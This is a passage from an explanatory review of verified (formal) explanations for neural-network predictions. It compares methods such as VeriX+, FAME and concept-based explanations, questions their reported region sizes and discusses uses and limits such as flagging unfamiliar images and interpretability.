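It is also unclear how far FAME's regions are from minimal. Boumazouza and colleagues define this distance as the number of unnecessary pixels the first stage leaves in the region, and report averages of 44 and 104 for the two digit networks. But the exact stage removed only about 1 and 9 pixels from those regions. The figures of 44 and 104 come from a column labelled "candidate-set", so they may instead count the pixels that still needed an exact check.

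The VeriX+ results also differ between the two papers:

| Network | VeriX+ in its own paper | VeriX+ in the FAME paper | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 179.5 | 280.2 | 224.4 |
| Digits, convolutional | 100.8 | 159.8 | 113.5 |
| Signs, fully connected | 333.6 | 313.4 | 332.7 |
| Signs, convolutional | 355.8 | 338.3 | 322.4 |

On both digit networks, FAME beats the VeriX+ results reported in the FAME paper but not those reported in the VeriX+ paper. The teams used different computers, and they may have used different images or time limits. A shorter time limit could produce larger regions, because VeriX+ keeps any pixel it can't settle in time. Combining the best numbers from each paper would be a mistake. FAME's advantage in region size is much less certain than its advantage in speed.

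### A deeper network

FAME's largest test used ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It has a little over 100,000 weights and at least 4,000 ReLUs, judging by its layer sizes. The network comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, and its creators trained it to resist small changes to the input. The test used a radius of 2/255, about 0.8% of the brightness range.

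VeriX+ with its exact verifier consistently ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME finished on every image, but a single round freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels because CROWN's bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 pixels, about 46% of the image, in about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

The paper then gives an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete method, which includes the final tests of individual pixels. Those tests can't make a freed pixel necessary again, so the two averages may come from different sets of images. The region covers either 53% or 76% of the image, depending on which average is right. The proof is valid either way, but a region that large gives little information about which part of the image mattered.

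Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME as the first method to scale to large networks while reducing the size of explanations. Bassan and colleagues had already explained a CIFAR-10 network with about 40 times as many weights, but at a much smaller radius. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies its method, FAVEX, to still larger convolutional networks, with hundreds of thousands of neurons. On networks with tens of millions of weights, FAVEX takes around an hour per image.

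That result depends on networks that their developers trained specifically to be easy to verify. According to the paper, explaining other architectures at scale will probably require better verifiers. The number of weights is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty. A network that resists small changes to its input can be easier to explain than a smaller one that doesn't, because loose bounds may still be enough to prove that its prediction stays the same.

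Larger images also take longer. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) tested a tool called ViTaX on fully connected networks with images of increasing size. Going from 28 × 28 to 78 × 78 pixels raised the time from about 2 to 15 seconds with one solver and from about 55 to 80 seconds with another. The faster solver's time grew almost in proportion to the number of pixels, but a 78 × 78 image still has only about an eighth as many pixels as the photographs used with Inception-v1.

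### From small transformers to language models

VeriX+ has also explained two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. For this network, VeriX+ reduced the average region from VeriX's 150.2 pixels to 91.2, and the time from 749 seconds to 378. For the other, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the regions averaged 15 tokens (words or parts of words) and took 37 seconds to find.

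In the film-review test, where every review was longer than 500 tokens, the average region size of 15 tokens describes only the cases where the method found a small region. VeriX+ left out every review whose region had 50 tokens or more, to focus on "meaningful" explanations, and doesn't report how many it excluded. As with images, the guarantee covers only small changes, here to the numbers that represent each word.

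*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* acknowledges that VeriX+ doesn't yet scale to large language models and attributes this to the difficulty of the underlying problem. Such models typically have billions of weights, at least a hundred times as many as the networks in FAVEX's hour-long searches. They can also take thousands of tokens as input, which would increase both the number of queries and the time each one takes.

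It is also harder to define when a language model's answer has changed. The film-review network outputs a single number that determines its classification, but a language model can express the same answer in many ways. Someone would have to specify mathematically which outputs count as the same answer before a verifier could look for a sufficient region. The simplest choice is to require the same next token, but a proof about one token wouldn't explain a whole response.

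## What can these regions be used for?

Verified regions take a lot of computation, so they are worth finding only if they show something that a method that needs less computation can't. Researchers have suggested using them to find faults in a network, flag inputs it may get wrong, compare training methods and check safety-related systems. SMUG's masks, which come with a weaker proof but work on larger networks, have a similar purpose.

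### Finding misleading cues

A classifier can give the right answer for a bad reason. Sahoo and colleagues show photographs that the network correctly labels "parallel bars" or "horizontal bars" even though SMUG's mask falls on the gymnast instead of the bars. They suggest that the network picked up this bias from its training data. This is plausible because photographs of gymnastics equipment often include a gymnast. Such a network might not recognise the bars in an empty gym.

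These examples were selected, and Sahoo and colleagues don't report how often the mask falls on the person or how often SMUG misses a cue the network uses. They also don't report removing the gymnast to see whether the prediction changes. A gymnast against a plain background has strong edges, which tend to raise first-layer attributions, so the mask might cover the gymnast even if the network relied mostly on the bars.

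One such check of SMUG used a picture of two cats. The network's confidence was 0.83 with only the large cat, 0.15 with only the small one and 0.84 with both, so the small cat added almost nothing. The region SMUG selected was concentrated on the large cat's face, which agrees with these scores. But this is one picture on a white background, and a method that favoured large objects would also have passed.

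### Flagging unfamiliar images

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* proposes treating a large region as a warning that the input may not be the kind of image the network is meant to classify. The VeriX+ team gave a digit classifier 900 images, 300 each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset. They cropped the photographs to the size of a digit image and converted them to greyscale. The digits tended to have smaller regions than the photographs.

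The team measured the separation with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph has a larger region than a randomly chosen digit. Guessing would score 50% and perfect separation would score 100%. Region size scored 93% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for traffic signs, better than the network's confidence.

This is an easy test, because a grey photograph looks nothing like a white stroke on a black background. Counting the pixels that are neither black nor white would probably separate the two groups well without a solver. Handwritten letters would be a harder and more realistic test. VeriX+ presents the test as an illustration of a use for formal explanations, not as an attempt to beat the best detection methods. Computation time is another obstacle, since finding a region takes many verifier queries, while the confidence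 score takes a single run of the network.

The warning also doesn't depend on where the pixels are. A region is usually large when many small changes can help flip the prediction, so its size may mostly reflect how close the input is to a decision boundary. An estimate of that distance that needs less computation might work just as well.

An earlier version of the paper also used region size to look for wrong predictions. The team collected 500 correctly and 500 incorrectly classified images each for digits and traffic signs. They trained a second classifier on 700 of each 1,000, using both region size and the network's confidence. On the remaining 300, it identified the wrong predictions with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for traffic signs. Because the classifier used both measures, these figures don't show how much region size added.

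Errors are also much rarer in normal use. Suppose a network classifies 94% of digits correctly, and the second classifier's 82% accuracy applies equally to right and wrong predictions. Out of 1,000 images, the second classifier would flag about 49 of the 60 errors and about 169 correct predictions, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged predictions would be wrong.

### Comparing training methods

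In adversarial training, a network also learns from images that an attack has slightly altered to fool it. VeriX+ trains one small digit network normally and another adversarially, attacking a random half of the training images after each pass through the data. It then compares the two networks' regions at a radius of 5%. It uses a third network to generate the attacked test images, so that the test doesn't favour either of the first two.

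Each cell in the table gives the average number of pixels in a region, followed by the share of images that needed no fixed pixels.

| Test images | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, classified correctly | 177.20 (4%) | 128.22 (52.3%) |
| Original, classified incorrectly | 398.85 (0.3%) | 311.14 (2%) |
| Attacked, classified correctly | 466.30 (0%) | 298.57 (6.7%) |
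| Attacked, classified incorrectly | 562.07 (0%) | 536.41 (0.3%) |

For correctly classified originals, the average region shrank by 28%. But the averages exclude images that needed no fixed pixels, and the share of such images rose from 4% to 52.3%, so the two averages cover different sets of images. If we count the excluded images as regions of zero pixels, the averages become about 170 and 61 pixels, a drop of 64%.

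Adversarial training makes a network's predictions less sensitive to small input changes, so a verifier can free more pixels and the remaining region is smaller. This explains the adversarially trained network's smaller regions more simply than the VeriX+ paper does, which suggests that the network has learned which pixels matter and so needs fewer of them. The smaller regions confirm that the training worked, as does the rise in accuracy on attacked images from 23.66% to 82.66%, but they don't show that the network bases its decisions on fewer pixels.

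### What can an aircraft engineer learn from a region?

The taxiway network described earlier is part of TaxiNet, a system that helps steer an aircraft using a camera on its right wing. For this network, VeriX+ lets each pixel outside the region change by up to 1% of the brightness range. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that is about 2.5 levels, which few people would notice.

An engineer could use the region to see where the estimate is sensitive, and would have good reason to investigate if many of its pixels lay on the sky or a distant building instead of the taxiway markings. VeriX+ also shows an image for which a transformer has a more compact region than a fully connected network. A more compact region doesn't make the transformer's estimate more accurate, since a network's estimate can be stable but wrong.

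The proof doesn't cover changes in the weather, shadows, worn markings or even the next image from the camera. Whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway also depends on its steering system and movement, which the solver's constraints don't include. The method takes more than six minutes per image, so it is too slow to run while the aircraft is moving, but it is useful for studying recorded images.

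Boumazouza and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at Airbus, describe the more modest purpose of understanding why a prediction is or isn't robust in a given setting. The proof supports this use, because when a verifier can't show that a prediction survives every small change, a region identifies pixels that would make the prediction safe if they stayed fixed.

### Is a smaller region easier to understand?

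Formal guarantees matter most when a wrong explanation could do harm. Bassan and colleagues point out that methods such as Anchors and sufficient input subsets don't prove that the features they select are sufficient. Someone who uses such an explanation to challenge a decision could find that it fails for a case nobody sampled. A verified region can't fail this way within its stated limits.

Boumazouza and colleagues argue that size is the only measure left for comparing regions, because the verifier guarantees that every region is faithful. They call a smaller explanation "strictly better" as long as it remains sufficient. By that standard, the best possible explanation is the empty region, which gives the user no information about individual features. Both they and the VeriX+ team leave images with empty regions out of their averages.

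Even the smaller regions may be too large for people to use. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five interacting ones. Verified regions for images often contain between 100 and several hundred pixels. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person can see 100 neighbouring pixels as one curved stroke. However, a pixel count does not distinguish that stroke from 100 pixels scattered across the image, which may form no recognisable shape.

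There is little direct evidence about how well people can make sense of such regions. In the overinterpretation study described earlier, people usually couldn't identify an image from the pixels that were enough for the network to classify it. But those pixels came from a heuristic search rather than a verifier, and people were asked to name the object, which doesn't test whether the pixels helped them understand the network. VeriX+ acknowledges that there is no consensus on using size as a measure of quality and suggests involving people in future evaluations. A useful study would test whether seeing a region helps people predict how the network will respond when the image changes.

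### When one input has several regions

One input can have several distinct sufficient regions, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes, so someone has to choose which one to show. The choice matters most when that person has a stake in the answer. Suppose x1 in the three-input network is a loan applicant's sex. A lender could truthfully present the region {x2, x3}, which leaves out x1, although {x1, x3} is just as valid. To show that sex plays no part, the lender would have to prove that x1 belongs to no minimal region.

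A user could ask for all the minimal regions instead, but there may be too many to read. A shorter summary might list the features that appear in every region and those that appear in none.

### Accepting a small chance of error

Another way to get shorter explanations is to let them fail occasionally. Koriche and colleagues fix the maximum number of features, k, and look for the set S with the lowest relevance error:

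P(f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z matches x on S)

In a hypothetical loan example, an explanation needs six conditions, including income, employment and citizenship, to strictly guarantee the decision. When limited to two conditions, the explanation keeps only income and debt-to-income ratio, and 2% of random applicants who match on both get a different decision.

Wu and colleagues call probabilistic guarantees "compromised". How much this matters depends partly on the distribution of the random inputs. The 2% describes real applicants only if that distribution resembles them. Koriche and colleagues use true-or-false features and make inputs less likely the more they differ from the original, at a rate set by a parameter σ (sigma). This is equivalent to flipping each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), but real features such as income and debt are often related.

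They also replace the set of features with a short linear formula that must match the network's output on the original input. In another hypothetical example, an applicant's interest rate of 8% breaks down into −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. A list of features couldn't show that the two features have opposite effects.

Finding the formula with the lowest relevance error is even harder than an ordinary NP-complete problem, because it combines a search with counting how many inputs fail. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, which is the average squared difference between the formula and the network, divided by four. They prove that

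relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ × fidelity error

With five features and a fidelity error of 0.02, this guarantees a relevance error of at most 64% when σ is 0 and all inputs are equally likely. When σ is 3, the limit falls to about 2.6%, but each feature then changes less than 5% of the time. With 20 features, a typical random input would therefore differ from the original in only about one feature. The stronger guarantee covers a smaller neighbourhood, as it does with the perturbation radius.

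The method only needs to run the network on sampled inputs, so it avoids encoding the layers as constraints. In tests, a mixed-integer solver found the best formula for the samples within seconds on small and medium problems, and a faster approximate method handled the largest ones. To apply the method to an image, a user would first have to divide the image into pieces that can be present or absent, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

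### Replacing pixels with concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for minimal sets of concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", instead of pixels. The method uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. Averaging CLIP's vectors for several captions about harbours gives a direction for that concept. A linear map connects CLIP's space to the internal representation of the network being explained. The method can then erase concepts from an image's representation and check whether the prediction changes.

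For some images of ships, keeping "harbour" and erasing everything else preserved the prediction. Such an explanation is much easier to read than a list of pixels, but one image can still have many of them. For satellite images of lakes that one network misclassified as pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image.

Canizales and colleagues deal with this by looking for sets that apply to many images. For each of the four groups of images they analyse in most detail, there was at least one erasure method with which five or fewer sets covered every image. Some overlap is unsurprising with thousands of sets to choose from, but two results suggest that the common sets reflect something specific to each group. The most common sets were usually similar when the researchers split a group in half, and individual sets covered a smaller share of the images when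 the researchers mixed different groups.

Some of the sets suggest that the networks rely on misleading cues. For example, one of the most common sets for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". However, a language model (Gemini 3 Pro), rather than people, judged which concepts were relevant. Canizales and colleagues also say that the quality of the linear maps may explain why some networks' explanations look more plausible than others. An odd concept could therefore come from an error in the linear map rather than a fault in the network.

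The guarantee is also weaker than the definition requires. A set is sufficient only if the prediction survives every combination of the other concepts, but the method checks only the case where all of them are erased. This is enough if restoring a concept can never undo the prediction. Canizales and colleagues support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it. The assumption fails in the three-input network, where keeping only x1 preserves class A but also restoring x2 loses it. When it fails, the method shows only that the prediction survives a blank baseline, applied to concepts instead of pixels.
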